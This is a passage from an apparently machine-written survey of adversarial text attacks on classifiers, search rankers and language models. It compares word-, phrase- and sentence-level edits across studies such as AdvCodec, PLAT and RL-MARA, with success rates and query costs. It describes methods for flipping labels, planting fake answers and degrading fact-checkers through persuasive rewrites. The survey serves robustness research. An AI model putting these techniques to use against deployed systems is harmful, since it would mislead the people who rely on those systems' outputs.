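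These counts include flips that change the text's meaning or make it less fluent, so replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" would count. SP-Attack adds some control over quality by trying the 50 words with the highest estimated flip capability throughout the text and picking the successful version with the best combination of similarity and fluency. Human annotators judged that 87 percent of its altered news items and 93 percent of its altered film reviews kept their original label, compared with 80 and 69 percent for TextFooler. If the rated texts were typical, about 72 percent of news items and 87 percent of film reviews had a valid one-word attack.

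SP-Attack and TextFooler differ in more than the number of words they change. SP-Attack doesn't have to use synonyms, and it needs the classifier's gradients to find its 50 words efficiently. An attacker without access to the gradients would have to get the list from someone who has access, such as an insider. The result still shows that a one-word limit is a weak safeguard when the attacker can choose the word freely.

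### Success with one to ten words

Most attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so their averages don't show how much each extra word adds to the success rate. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, changed a fixed number of words in Polish texts. They ranked the words using a small classifier, altered the top-ranked ones, and tested the altered texts on that classifier and on larger language models. The table shows success rates for a Polish version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, averaged over five datasets. SHAP is a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction.

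| Type of change | Words chosen by | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 5 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | SHAP | 5.3% | 9.6% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 24.9% |
| Keyboard typos | Gradient | 2.9% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Related words | SHAP | 2.1% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 9.8% |

With typos in words chosen with SHAP, the first word added 5.3 percentage points, while each of the last five added about 1.6 on average. The choice of words again mattered. Choosing words by gradient did little better than choosing at random, and typos in ten words chosen that way achieved about as much as typos in three or four chosen with SHAP. All these rates are far below those of SP-Attack because Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not try different versions against the target and keep the best.

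They also plotted success against the number of altered words for Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, and treated any type of change that fooled it more than 5 percent of the time as a sign of weakness. Averaged over these word counts, keyboard typos fooled Mistral on 34.8 percent of the texts in a cyberbullying test, 17.5 percent of product reviews and 7.6 percent of contract clauses. Replacing words with related ones fooled it on 5.6, 10.3 and 2.2 percent, respectively. A typo and a replacement count equally toward a word budget, but typos fooled the model more often in all three tests.

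### Separate budgets for edits and queries

A query budget limits how many times the attacker may send text to the model, whereas an edit budget limits changes to the text. The attack on the soup review changed two words but used 26 queries: one for the original text, 21 to test the deletions and four to test substitutes. Queries can cost money, and a stream of nearly identical texts can reveal an attack.

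*Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) measured both quantities for attacks on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Each attack below succeeded on at least 97 percent of texts.

| Attack | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| SememePSO | 8.1% | 104,624 |
| PWWS | 7.4% | 1,439 |
| BERT-Attack | 4.2% | 787 |
| TextFooler | 14.1% | 107 |
| E2A | 4.1% | 39 |
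| Enhos and colleagues | 5.4% | 27 |

Using more queries did not reliably reduce the number of words changed. SememePSO, which searches with a large population of candidate texts, used about 3,800 times as many queries as the attack by Enhos and colleagues and changed more words. Their attack needs so few queries because it uses a dictionary of substitutions that worked in earlier attacks. Its average query count excludes the queries used to build the dictionary, but those don't have to go to the target model. With a dictionary built on a similar model, the attack still succeeded 99.3 percent of the time with 30 queries.

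Query limits are harder to meet when the model returns only a label, because without a confidence score the attacker can't tell whether a change has brought the text closer to flipping the label. Two attacks from 2026 take opposite approaches to this problem.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words that keep the model's prediction stable. It tests a candidate group by keeping those words fixed, changing the others and checking how often the label stays the same. If the label usually stays the same, those words are probably the ones to attack. In one film review, keeping "great" alone did not preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" did. The attack uses up to 80 percent of its queries to find the group, then replaces the words in it with similar ones.

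The attack in *LBA* first swaps words for random synonyms until the model's label flips. It then tries other synonyms at the changed positions and restores original words where it can. It uses past results to choose positions and can return to an earlier one. Ordinary greedy search fixes each choice before moving on, which can rule out good combinations.

Depending on the attack, extra queries can raise the success rate or reduce the share of words changed. In the *LBA* tests on Yelp reviews, tripling the query budget from 200 to 600 raised TextFooler's success rate from 32 to 80 percent, while its share of changed words rose only from 7.7 to 8.3 percent. TextFooler starts from the original text and has access to the model's confidence scores, so it uses extra queries to change the model's prediction on more reviews. LBA's attack already succeeded on 97 percent of reviews with 200 queries,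 and the extra queries reduced its share of changed words from 8.2 to 6.6 percent.

A limit on edits can affect an attack's success far more than the query budget. The PivotAttack and *LBA* papers both tested TextHoaxer, the attack by Ye and colleagues, against BERT on short film reviews with 100 queries. The PivotAttack tests limited changed words, and TextHoaxer succeeded 37 percent of the time and changed 4.9 percent of the words. The *LBA* paper reports no such limit, and there TextHoaxer succeeded 94 percent of the time and changed 16.9 percent. The two papers used separately trained models and separately drawn samples, but the limit on edits probably explains most of the gap.

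Some of the extra successes without a limit are invalid. When ten volunteers labelled film reviews altered by LBA's attack, their labels matched the original labels only 70 percent of the time with 100 queries, but 91 percent of the time for longer reviews with 700 queries.

With 100 queries, PivotAttack fooled BERT on 47.5 percent of short film reviews and 9.7 percent of Yelp reviews, changing about one word on average on both datasets. Its method of choosing words helped only moderately. When Liang and colleagues chose the group of words at random instead, success against an LSTM on Yelp fell from 16.8 to 13.7 percent.

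Both papers also tested language models that classify by following written instructions. PivotAttack had a 93.5 percent success rate on Yahoo questions against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. But that model had labelled only 23.7 percent of the unedited questions correctly, so its answers were probably easy to change. After the model was trained on the task, its accuracy rose to 64 percent and the attack's success rate fell to 46.2 percent. On Yelp reviews, where the trained model was 98.3 percent accurate, the attack succeeded only 3.9 percent of the time. With 200 queries per Yelp review, *LBA* had success rates of 63 percent against LLaMA 2 and 51 percent against a GPT-4o-mini model. It changed 13 percent of the words against LLaMA 2 and 22 percent against GPT-4o-mini, so attacks on the stronger model took more edits and still succeeded less often.

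### Controlling more than a label

When the attacker wants to control a whole passage of output, the number of attacked positions has to grow with the length of that passage. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, tested how many output tokens an attacker could dictate exactly. Most of the experiments altered activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, and the results fit a straight line:

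t_max = κ × a,

where a is the number of attacked positions, t_max is the largest number of output tokens the attacker can fix, and κ here is a constant for each model, unrelated to the flip capability of a word.

In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker who controlled the activations at one position could dictate about 24 output tokens. Replacing input tokens was much weaker, and it took about eight of them to control one output token. Fort attributes the difference to the amount of information the attacker controls. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 provides about 16 bits, while the activations at one position consist of hundreds of numbers. Per bit, the strength of the two attacks was within a factor of two.

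This may help explain why changing one or two words can be enough to fool a classifier. At eight input tokens per output token, an attacker needs about eight bits of input to control each bit of output, and a choice between two labels is one bit. A word with 15 possible substitutes gives the attacker 16 options, counting the original word, or four bits, so by this rough arithmetic two words would be enough. The analogy is loose, because Fort studied small text-generating models and let the attacker use any token, however badly it fit the text.

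Fort always attacked the first tokens of the input, so the experiments don't show whether attacking scattered positions would give the same control. Control did not weaken with up to 100 tokens of other text between the attacked activations and the output, and it declined slowly beyond that. At about 1,000 tokens, the activations of the first token could still determine about eight tokens of output.

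## Attacking a whole sentence, and what it costs compared with attacking words

A word-level attacker can test, keep or undo each edit separately. A sentence-level attacker changes many words at once, and the new words have to fit together as a sentence. The sentence-level attacker therefore usually has fewer independent choices for the same amount of text, but can make changes that no series of synonym swaps could produce, such as adding a new fact or changing the tone.

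### Added sentences, paraphrases and style changes

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) lists paraphrasing, translating a text into another language and back, and distracting edits as sentence-level attacks. These methods and changes of style fall into three groups that differ in what they leave unchanged.

| Type | What the attacker does | What stays the same | Example from the soup review |
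|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence | Inserts a new sentence | Every word of the original | "My cousin once had a perfect evening at a different restaurant." |
| Paraphrase | Rewords a sentence neutrally, sometimes by translating it and back | The meaning and the tone | "It took an hour for the bill to reach us." |
| Style change | Rewrites a sentence in another register | The facts | "We sat there forever, like an hour, just to get the bill." |

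Adding a sentence leaves everything the model needs for the correct answer in its original wording. A paraphrase replaces that wording, so it tests whether the model depended on particular phrases. A style change also alters the tone, which can be evidence in a task such as predicting a star rating.

Style changes can extend to much freer rewriting. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite factual claims with persuasion techniques, such as slogans and vague wording. Each rewrite had to preserve whether the claim was true or false, but it could lose detail. In one case, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months".

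Sentence-level attackers can also search for damaging edits. Dubrovsky and colleagues had a language model write several paraphrases of each exam question, then kept those that made one chosen model fail but didn't change other models' answers.

A defence against one type of edit may not work against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested search systems and reward models and found that training them to resist token swaps left them poorly protected against inserted text. The study's success rates for the two attacks are not directly comparable, because a token-swap attack on a search system had to lift an irrelevant passage to first place, whereas inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage counted as a success if it raised the passage's score at all.

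### How AdvCodec attacks at both levels

Studies of word and sentence attacks often differ in their search methods and quality limits as well as in the unit they change. AdvCodec, which Wang and colleagues published as T3 in 2020, removes many of these differences by using one system for both kinds of attack. Its concat attack adds a sentence and adjusts it until the target model gives the output the attacker wants.

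The system represents a sentence by its dependency tree, which links each word to the word it grammatically depends on. In "the waiter ignored us", "ignored" is the root, "waiter" and "us" depend on it, and "the" depends on "waiter". The attack has five steps.

1. **Choose a seed.** The attacker starts with an ordinary sentence. For a review, this can be any sentence of at least three words from the review itself.
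2. **Encode it.** A recurrent network called a tree-LSTM works from the individual words up to the root and combines their features. The embedding at the root then represents the whole sentence.
3. **Perturb it.** The sentence-level version changes the root embedding. The word-level version changes the embeddings of the individual words at the leaves, and a mask can restrict which ones.
4. **Decode it.** A second network starts at the root and works down the same tree, producing one word at each position.
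5. **Test it.** The attacker adds the decoded sentence to the text and runs the target model. If the attack fails, the system adjusts the perturbation and decodes again, for up to 100 steps.

At each position j, the decoder uses information from the word above it in the tree, i:

oⱼ, hⱼ = LSTM([hᵢ; wᵢ; dᵢⱼ]) and yⱼ = W · oⱼ + b.

Here hᵢ is the hidden state at the word above, wᵢ is the embedding of the word chosen there, and dᵢⱼ represents the grammatical relation between the two positions. The output yⱼ contains a score for every word in the vocabulary. Each choice depends on the ones above it, so a change at the root can affect every word in the sentence.

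Wang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder together on 500,000 Yelp reviews to reproduce sentences from their embeddings and trees. The training minimised

L = −E[log p(x | s, E(x, s))],

where x is a sentence, s is its tree, E(x, s) is its embedding, p is the probability the decoder assigns to the original sentence, and the outer E denotes an average over the training sentences. The decoder therefore learned to produce words that fit a given grammatical structure, although nothing guarantees that its output is grammatical after a perturbation.

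To find the perturbation z*, the attack solves

minimise ‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*).

The first term is the size of the perturbation, and the constant c determines how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model. A larger c allows the sentence to move further from the seed. For a classifier, the second term is

f(z′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ ),

where z′ = z + z*, t is the label the attacker wants and Zᵢ is the model's raw score for label i after it reads the text with the decoded sentence. Suppose the attacker wants five stars, which has a score of 1.5, and the highest score for any other rating is 4.0. Then f is 2.5. It reaches zero when the five-star score catches up, and κ sets how large a lead the attack tries to build after that.

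The size penalty measures how far the added sentence's embedding moves from the seed. It doesn't count changed words or compare the new sentence with the original review, so it isn't a perturbation budget in the usual sense. The amount of added text depends on the seed, because the decoder fills each position in the seed's tree. Both versions of the attack therefore produce a sentence of the same length from the same seed.

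For question answering, the attack adds up two such terms, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of attack. The position-targeted attack aimed to make the model take its answer from a chosen place in the added sentence, and it could change the words there. The answer-targeted attack fixed those words as a particular fake answer, such as "donald trump".

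The success of the word-level attack depended heavily on the seed, the sentence it started from. With the same maximum number of steps, the attack reduced BERT's exact-match score (the percentage of answers identical to the correct one) from 81.2 to 67.9 when it started from a random sentence, to 50.6 when it started from a copy of the answer sentence with a different answer, and to 29.3 when it started from a statement built out of the question.

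### Success at sentence and word level

On Yelp reviews, the targeted attack tried to turn ratings below three stars into five and ratings above three into one. The table shows white-box success rates for a single added sentence. Seq2Sick, an older word-level attack that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, could edit only the added sentence.

| Classifier | Goal | AdvCodec, sentence level | AdvCodec, word level | Seq2Sick |
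|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Targeted | 46.6% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| BERT | Untargeted | 63.7% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Self-attentive | Targeted | 75.6% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Self-attentive | Untargeted | 81.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% |

The sentence-level attack's targeted success rate was 52 percentage points lower than the word-level attack's against BERT and 20 points lower against the self-attentive classifier. The untargeted figures understate the gap because BERT got about 30 percent of the reviews wrong without any edit. The sentence-level attack raised that error rate by about 34 percentage points, and the word-level attack raised it by about 70.

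The word-level version was also stronger on SQuAD questions. The table gives exact-match scores, so a lower number means a more damaging attack. The table also includes Jia and Liang's AddSent for comparison.

| Attack | BERT | BiDAF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| AdvCodec, sentence level, position-targeted | 49.1 | 29.3 |
| AdvCodec, word level, position-targeted | 29.3 | 15.0 |
| AdvCodec, sentence level, answer-targeted | 50.9 | 30.2 |
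| AdvCodec, word level, answer-targeted | 43.2 | 21.0 |
| AddSent | 46.8 | 25.3 |

Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model gave exactly the fake answer the attacker wanted, which a lower score alone doesn't show. BERT did so on 32.1 percent of questions under the sentence-level attack and 43.4 percent under the word-level attack. For BiDAF, the rates were 53.3 and 71.2 percent.

On questions, word-level attacks lost much of their advantage over sentence-level attacks when the attacker reused the text against a different model. With position-targeted text written against BERT, the advantage was 19.8 points on that model, 14.7 on a separately trained BERT and 1.2 on BiDAF. With text written against BiDAF, it fell from 14.3 points to 7.8 on another BiDAF and 4.9 on BERT. This suggests that changing words individually helped the attack exploit quirks of the model it was written against.

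The results on reviews were less consistent. The targeted gap fell from 52 to 18 points when text written against BERT was reused on the self-attentive classifier, but rose from 20 to 31 points when text written against the self-attentive classifier was reused on BERT. A black-box attacker who has to transfer text from another model therefore can't count on the same advantage from word-level attacks as a white-box attacker.

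### What people thought of the added text

Wang and colleagues compared language quality using 600 pairs of adversarial texts. Both texts in a pair came from the same paragraph and seed, one through the word-level version of the attack and the other through the sentence-level version. At least five crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority preferred the sentence-level text in 65.67 percent of cases. They preferred the word-level text in about 206 pairs, so attacking the whole sentence often improved the language, but far from always.

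This judgement was also relative, so the preferred text could still be poor. One sentence-level attack added "donald trump ends a program on 1988", which is awkward but understandable. A word-level attack added "she did for her ft in evening donald trump", which is much harder to follow.

Better language did not help people choose the correct answer. On 100 reviews, majority-vote accuracy fell from 0.95 on the original text to 0.82 on both the sentence-level and word-level versions. However, these two results don't compare added sentences under the same conditions, because the sentence-level examples came from the concat attack and the word-level examples from the scatter attack.

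The question-answering test did add sentences in both the word-level and sentence-level attacks. People's F1 score was 91.0 on the original passages, 82.9 with the word-level additions and 81.8 with the sentence-level ones. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the drop to noise in the vote, because they broke ties between answers at random. When they chose the tied answer closest to the truth, the word-level score rose to 89.2. This correction may overstate the effect of noise, because the same rule might also raise the score on the original passages.

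### Do grammar constraints explain the gap?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the sentence-level attack succeeds less often because its decoder has to follow a dependency tree, which makes it harder to find a sentence that is both grammatical and adversarial. They point out that Seq2Sick, which has no such constraint, did better. But their word-level attack uses the same tree decoder and did better still, so the tree alone can't explain why the sentence-level attack did worse.

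The two versions differ more clearly in how many numbers the attacker can adjust. The root embedding has 300, and the word-level version has 300 for each word. Sentences added to reviews averaged 19 tokens, so the word-level attacker can adjust about 5,700 numbers. The word-level attacker can also change one word with little effect on the others, whereas any change to the root embedding may alter the whole sentence.

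The question-answering results fit this explanation. Fixing the fake answer gives the attacker less freedom, and it weakened the word-level attack on BERT by 13.9 points of exact match. It weakened the sentence-level attack by only 1.8 points, perhaps because that attack already had little control over individual words.

Another experiment in the same paper replaced the tree-based encoder and decoder with sequential ones, which had no grammatical tree to follow. The attacker again perturbed a single embedding for the whole sentence. This attack was weaker, leaving BiDAF with an exact-match score of 51.3, compared with 29.3 under the tree-based sentence-level attack. If the tree were the main obstacle, removing it should have made the attack stronger. The test isn't conclusive, since the sequential networks may have been worse at turning a perturbed embedding back into useful text.

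AddSent gives another reason to doubt that good grammar weakens an attack so much. People corrected its sentences, yet it did more damage than AdvCodec's sentence-level version on both question-answering models. But AddSent had an advantage, because the attacker could try several sentences and keep the one that did the most damage.

Grammar may still explain part of the gap, because people more often preferred the sentence-level text, and some word-level attacks probably succeeded only with badly formed sentences. A direct test would apply the same grammar and fluency limits to the output of both versions and compare the remaining successes. The experiment measures how much an attack gains from freedom within an added sentence of a given length. It doesn't show whether changing words is more effective than changing sentences when the two methods alter different amounts of text.

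### Rewording questions for newer models

Researchers have since compared the two levels on systems newer than BERT and BiDAF. Most of these comparisons apply one or a few fixed changes to each input and measure the average loss. Because they don't search for the most damaging edit, they test sensitivity to wording more than resistance to an attacker.

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested 23 models on questions reworded in two ways. They either replaced words with synonyms throughout a question or kept the words and rearranged the sentence, for example by changing active voice to passive. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, synonyms lowered the models' scores far more than rearrangement did.

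In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, and six open-weight models. Their word-level changes were typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. For each kind of change, they recorded the largest drop in score on each test, then averaged these drops over six multiple-choice tests.

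The table also includes results from Leite and colleagues, who tested fact-checking models on FEVER, a set of short claims about facts in Wikipedia. The models received the correct evidence with each claim. All figures are percentage-point losses in F1 for SQuAD and in accuracy for the other tests.

| Study | Model and task | Loss from word-level edits | Loss from sentence-level edits |
|---|---|---|---|
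| Kostić and colleagues | 23 models, MMLU | 7.72 (synonyms) | 1.64 (rearrangement) |
| Kostić and colleagues | 23 models, SQuAD | 3.38 (synonyms) | 2.72 (rearrangement) |
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, six tests | 6.49 (typos and spacing) | 0.38 (paraphrase) |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, six tests | 9.32 (typos and spacing) | 5.66 (paraphrase) |
| Leite and colleagues | Mistral-7B, FEVER | 8.1 (synonyms) | 3.8 (paraphrase) |

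Word-level edits did more harm in every row, but they may also have changed the meaning more. In an MMLU example from Kostić and colleagues, the correct answer to a question about Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, and the synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities". A model that can describe the theory correctly could reasonably give that answer a lower probability.

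In their SQuAD test, which protected the exact words of the correct answer, the gap between the two kinds of edit was much smaller. Romanou and colleagues count rewording questions with synonyms as paraphrase, and their paraphrases had almost no effect on most models. Both results suggest that much of the word-level loss comes from damage to key terms or to the spelling of words.

Leite and colleagues took synonyms from WordNet, and Chiang and Lee found that this kind of dictionary often supplies synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. Leite and colleagues replaced only 10 percent of eligible words, or roughly one word in a typical eight-token FEVER claim, but one badly chosen word can make such a short claim hard to match with its evidence. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found the same problem when a language model graded student answers. Synonym substitution reduced the model's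 reliability the most and paraphrasing had a negligible effect, but in some failures the synonyms had changed the answer's meaning or broken its grammar.

The pattern extends to models that write code. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports that word-level changes to the task description reduced one model's performance by 24.08 percent, and sentence-level changes by 4.88 percent.

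Larger models were not always more robust either. In the tests by Kostić and colleagues, larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, though they tended to lose less on SQuAD. The weakest models had little accuracy to lose on MMLU. One with a billion parameters scored 25.7 percent before the edits, about the same as guessing among four options.

### When rewriting does more damage

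Paraphrasing can be the stronger attack when the task depends on wording. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) tested a detector of AI-written text and found that paraphrasing sentences reduced its accuracy more than replacing words with synonyms did. Paraphrasing also changed more of the text, so the result doesn't show which attack is more effective for the same amount of change.

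In the fact-checking experiments, persuasive rewriting, which is freer than neutral paraphrasing, lowered accuracy much more. With evidence available, Mistral-7B classified 91.4 percent of the original FEVER claims correctly. Its accuracy was 87.6 percent after paraphrasing, 89.0 percent after a switch to informal style and 76.0 percent after persuasive rewriting with a randomly chosen technique. The persuasive rewrites added fewer than 1.5 tokens per claim on average, so extra length is unlikely to explain the difference.

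Leite and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could try 15 persuasion techniques on each claim and keep the most damaging result. Mistral's accuracy fell to 15.0 percent under this attack. Most of the additional loss came from being able to choose among 15 versions, whereas the synonym and paraphrase attacks had only one version per claim. A fair comparison would give those attackers 15 versions to choose from too.

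Some persuasive rewrites probably also changed claims more than a strict test should allow. Leite and colleagues had people check a sample and kept only the techniques that preserved the original verdict in more than 80 percent of cases. With those techniques, less than 1.5 percent of rewrites turned a true claim false or a false one true, but others may have become too vague to verify. That vagueness could help explain why RoBERTa, given the evidence, rejected 39.2 percent of the true claims it had previously accepted but accepted only 7.0 percent of the false claims it had previously rejected.

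Attacking whole sentences can also take fewer queries, because each attempt changes more text. In *Breaking the Reviewer*, for example, style rewriting needed roughly half as many queries as word substitution.

### Added text and current models

Current models are still vulnerable to added text, even when the original text is unchanged. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an added passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The median problem had 226 words, and the median passage added 37, or about 16 percent.

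The irrelevant passage reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average. It lowered the scores of 37 of the 38 models, and the worst-affected model lost 27.3 points. Models that reason through a problem by default lost about as much as models without a reasoning mode. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss caused by the passage. Each problem used a single fixed passage, with no search for wording that would fool a particular model.

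Much larger additions can be harmless if the model can easily identify them as irrelevant. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems. Most of the open-weight models stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, and several made no errors with 128. The exceptions included a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, whose accuracy fell to 65 percent with 64 rules.

Short additions can do more harm than long ones, partly because they can resemble the question more closely. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that as distracting text grew more similar to the question, reasoning models became less accurate and wrote longer chains of reasoning. The length of the distracting text had no such effect. Similarly, when AdvCodec was tested on BERT, a seed sentence built from the question did far more damage than a random one. Limiting inserted words therefore controls only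 part of the strength of an added-text attack, and testers should also report how closely the new text resembles the question.

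## Dividing one budget between sentences and words

An attacker can rewrite sentences and swap words in the same text. Lei and colleagues built a joint attack that does both, with a separate limit for each level:

1. Split the text into sentences and collect up to 15 paraphrases of each, leaving out any that fall below the similarity limit.
2. Try the paraphrases on the classifier and keep the one that most raises the score of the label the attacker wants. Repeat until that score reaches 0.7 or the share of sentences runs out (20 percent, or 60 percent for emails).
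3. If the score has reached 0.7, stop.
4. Otherwise, collect up to 15 substitutes for each word of the paraphrased text. Swap words with the gradient-guided greedy search until the score reaches 0.7 or the attack has changed 20 percent of the words.

In one example, the attack paraphrased one sentence in a review of a dog groomer, which changed an LSTM's classification from positive to negative, with full confidence both times. "The pricing is also cheaper than some of the big name conglomerates out there" became "The price is cheaper than some of the big names below". The paraphrase made six word edits in a review of about 210 words, but none of them count toward the word budget.

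The procedure can also make more changes than it needs. It paraphrases sentences first, even if a single synonym would have been enough. With two labels, it keeps editing after the model's answer has flipped, until the wrong label reaches 0.7. Step 4 checks each swap's meaning and fluency against the paraphrased text, so the final text can drift further from the original than the limits on either would allow.

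### Success as both limits rise

Lei and colleagues attacked LSTM classifiers with limits on how much of the text could be changed, ranging from 0 to 60 percent of the sentences and from 0 to 30 percent of the words. On Yelp, with a 10 percent word limit, the success rate rose from about 5 percent to almost 60 percent when the attack could first paraphrase up to 60 percent of the sentences. Paraphrasing helped most when the word limit was low.

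Paraphrasing also gave the attack a much larger budget. In a 200-word review with ten sentences of equal length, the word limit allows 20 changes, while the six sentences the attack may rewrite contain 120 words. Each step up the grid increases the total budget, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a second budget rather than the best way to divide a fixed one.

### Does the joint attack need fewer changes?

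Lei and colleagues conclude that the joint attack fools classifiers more often, and with fewer word changes, than a greedy word attack that Kuleshov and colleagues published in 2018, which could change up to 50 percent of the words. The table shows classifier accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The last column shows a rerun of the word attack with the same substitutes as the joint attack.

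| Classifier and dataset | No attack | Joint attack | Word attack, published | Word attack, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, news | 93.1% | 35.4% | 71.0% | 70.5% |
| Convolutional, emails | 99.1% | 48.6% | 64.5% | 63.5% |
| Convolutional, Yelp | 93.6% | 23.1% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| LSTM, news | 93.3% | 16.5% | 37.0% | 22.8% |
| LSTM, emails | 99.7% | 31.1% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 29.2% |

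The joint attack did more damage in every row except the last, the LSTM on Yelp, where the published word attack was stronger and the rerun was about equal.

The claim of fewer changes is based only on the swapped words. A fifth of the sentences contains about a fifth of the words, so the joint attack could alter up to about 40 percent of a review or news article, which is still below the word attack's 50 percent. In emails, however, it could alter up to about 80 percent. These are upper limits, and the actual totals may have been much lower.

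The joint attack also used a better method to choose words. The earlier word-only tests on the convolutional classifier allow an estimate of how much this mattered. The next table converts the accuracies above into the share of correctly classified texts that each attack flipped, and adds the word-only success rates.

| Attack | News | Emails | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard greedy search, 50% of words | 24% | 36% | 56% |
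| Gradient-guided search, 20% of words | 45% | 45% | 56% |
| Joint attack, 20% of words plus sentences | 62% | 51% | 75% |

By this estimate, paraphrasing added 17 percentage points on news, 6 on emails and 19 on Yelp. On news and emails, more than half of the joint attack's lead over the older attack came from the better word search. These figures are rough, because the two experiments may have counted success differently. Standard greedy search flipped 28 percent of news articles in the word-only test with a limit of 20 percent, but it appears to flip fewer here, even with a limit of 50 percent.

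Lei and colleagues also showed 60 texts, half of them altered, to five people. The majority label was correct for all the altered Yelp reviews, 80 percent of the altered emails and 50 percent of the altered news articles. The raters judged altered texts about as likely as originals to have been written by a person.

This is weak evidence that the edits preserve meaning. If the texts were divided evenly among the datasets, each percentage rests on ten altered texts, and a perfect score on ten is compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent. On news, 50 percent is what people would get by guessing between real and fake. The raters also didn't judge whether an altered text meant the same as its original. They saw no texts from a word-only attack, so the test can't show that paraphrasing makes the edits less harmful to the text.

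### Phrases as a middle case

A phrase is longer than a word but usually shorter than a sentence, so an attacker can rephrase it while leaving most of the sentence unchanged. *Phrase-Level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) presents a phrase-level attack called PLAT.

PLAT uses a parser to find the phrases in a text, then attacks them greedily, starting with the most influential, as TextFooler does with words. It replaces each phrase with a blank, and BART, a language model that can fill a blank with several words, generates 5,000 candidate replacements. A candidate may be up to three tokens longer than the original phrase.

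Before choosing the most damaging candidate, PLAT removes any that seem to belong to another class. For a phrase b in a text with the label y, it calculates

R(b) = L(b, y) ÷ max L(b, y′),

where L(b, y) is the likelihood of the phrase according to a language model trained on texts with that label, and the maximum is over all other labels y′. PLAT requires R to be at least 1. One negative review complained that the quality of the food had "really plummeted". PLAT changed this to "also somewhat plummeted", which is still a complaint. CLARE, a word-level attack, changed "plummeted" to "soared", which reverses the meaning.

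The table compares PLAT with attacks at other levels against a BERT classifier. Edit distance is measured in words, relative to the length of the text. MAYA (2021) combines word swaps with paraphrases of larger parts of a sentence, while StyleAdv, as used here, rewrites the whole text.

| Attack | Unit | Yelp, success | Yelp, edit distance | News, success | News, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
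| TextFooler | Word | 94.5% | 0.11 | 65.5% | 0.29 |
| CLARE | Word | 97.3% | 0.07 | 68.0% | 0.09 |
| PLAT | Phrase | 98.4% | 0.17 | 95.7% | 0.34 |
| MAYA | Mixed | 97.0% | 0.43 | 94.2% | 0.64 |
| StyleAdv | Sentence | 90.1% | 0.96 | 79.6% | 0.97 |

Lei, Cao and colleagues caution against directly comparing edit distances between phrase-level and word-level attacks, because changing phrases alters more words. Those extra words still count against a fixed budget, though. On Yelp, PLAT changed more than twice as much text as CLARE and succeeded only 1.1 percentage points more often. On news, it changed almost four times as much text and succeeded 27.7 points more often.

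The extra words also improved fluency. On Yelp, replacing PLAT's phrase edits with word swaps lowered the edit distance from 0.17 to 0.09, but raised perplexity from 56.8 to 92.8 and doubled the number of new grammar errors.

PLAT's advantage is larger if only attacks that keep the original sentiment count. People judged that 77.1 percent of its successful Yelp edits did so, compared with 49.8 percent for CLARE and 53.5 percent for MAYA. Multiplying these figures by the attacks' success rates gives adjusted success rates of about 76 percent for PLAT, 48 percent for CLARE and 52 percent for MAYA. Some of this gain probably comes from the label filter, which a word-level attack could use too. Even PLAT preserved the full meaning in only 39.8 percent of cases.

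### One count for words, phrases and sentences

Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, counted all three kinds of edit against one budget. Their attack on search systems, RL-MARA, edits a low-ranked document so that it ranks higher for a particular query.

The attacker may change 25 terms per document. A word edit counts as 1 term, a phrase edit as 2 to 5, and a sentence edit as 6 to 10. The attacker could therefore change 25 single words, five phrases of five words, or two ten-word sentences and five single words.

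RL-MARA first trains a substitute ranker to imitate the target. One network then marks each position in the document for a word edit, a phrase edit, a sentence edit or no change. Existing attacks propose the new text: PRADA for words, PLAT for phrases and PAT for sentences. A second network adds these edits one at a time until the budget runs out. Both networks learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts them to earn a higher total reward. If an edit lowers the document's relevance score, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is

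reward = (gain in relevance score ÷ terms spent) + 0.2 × naturalness,

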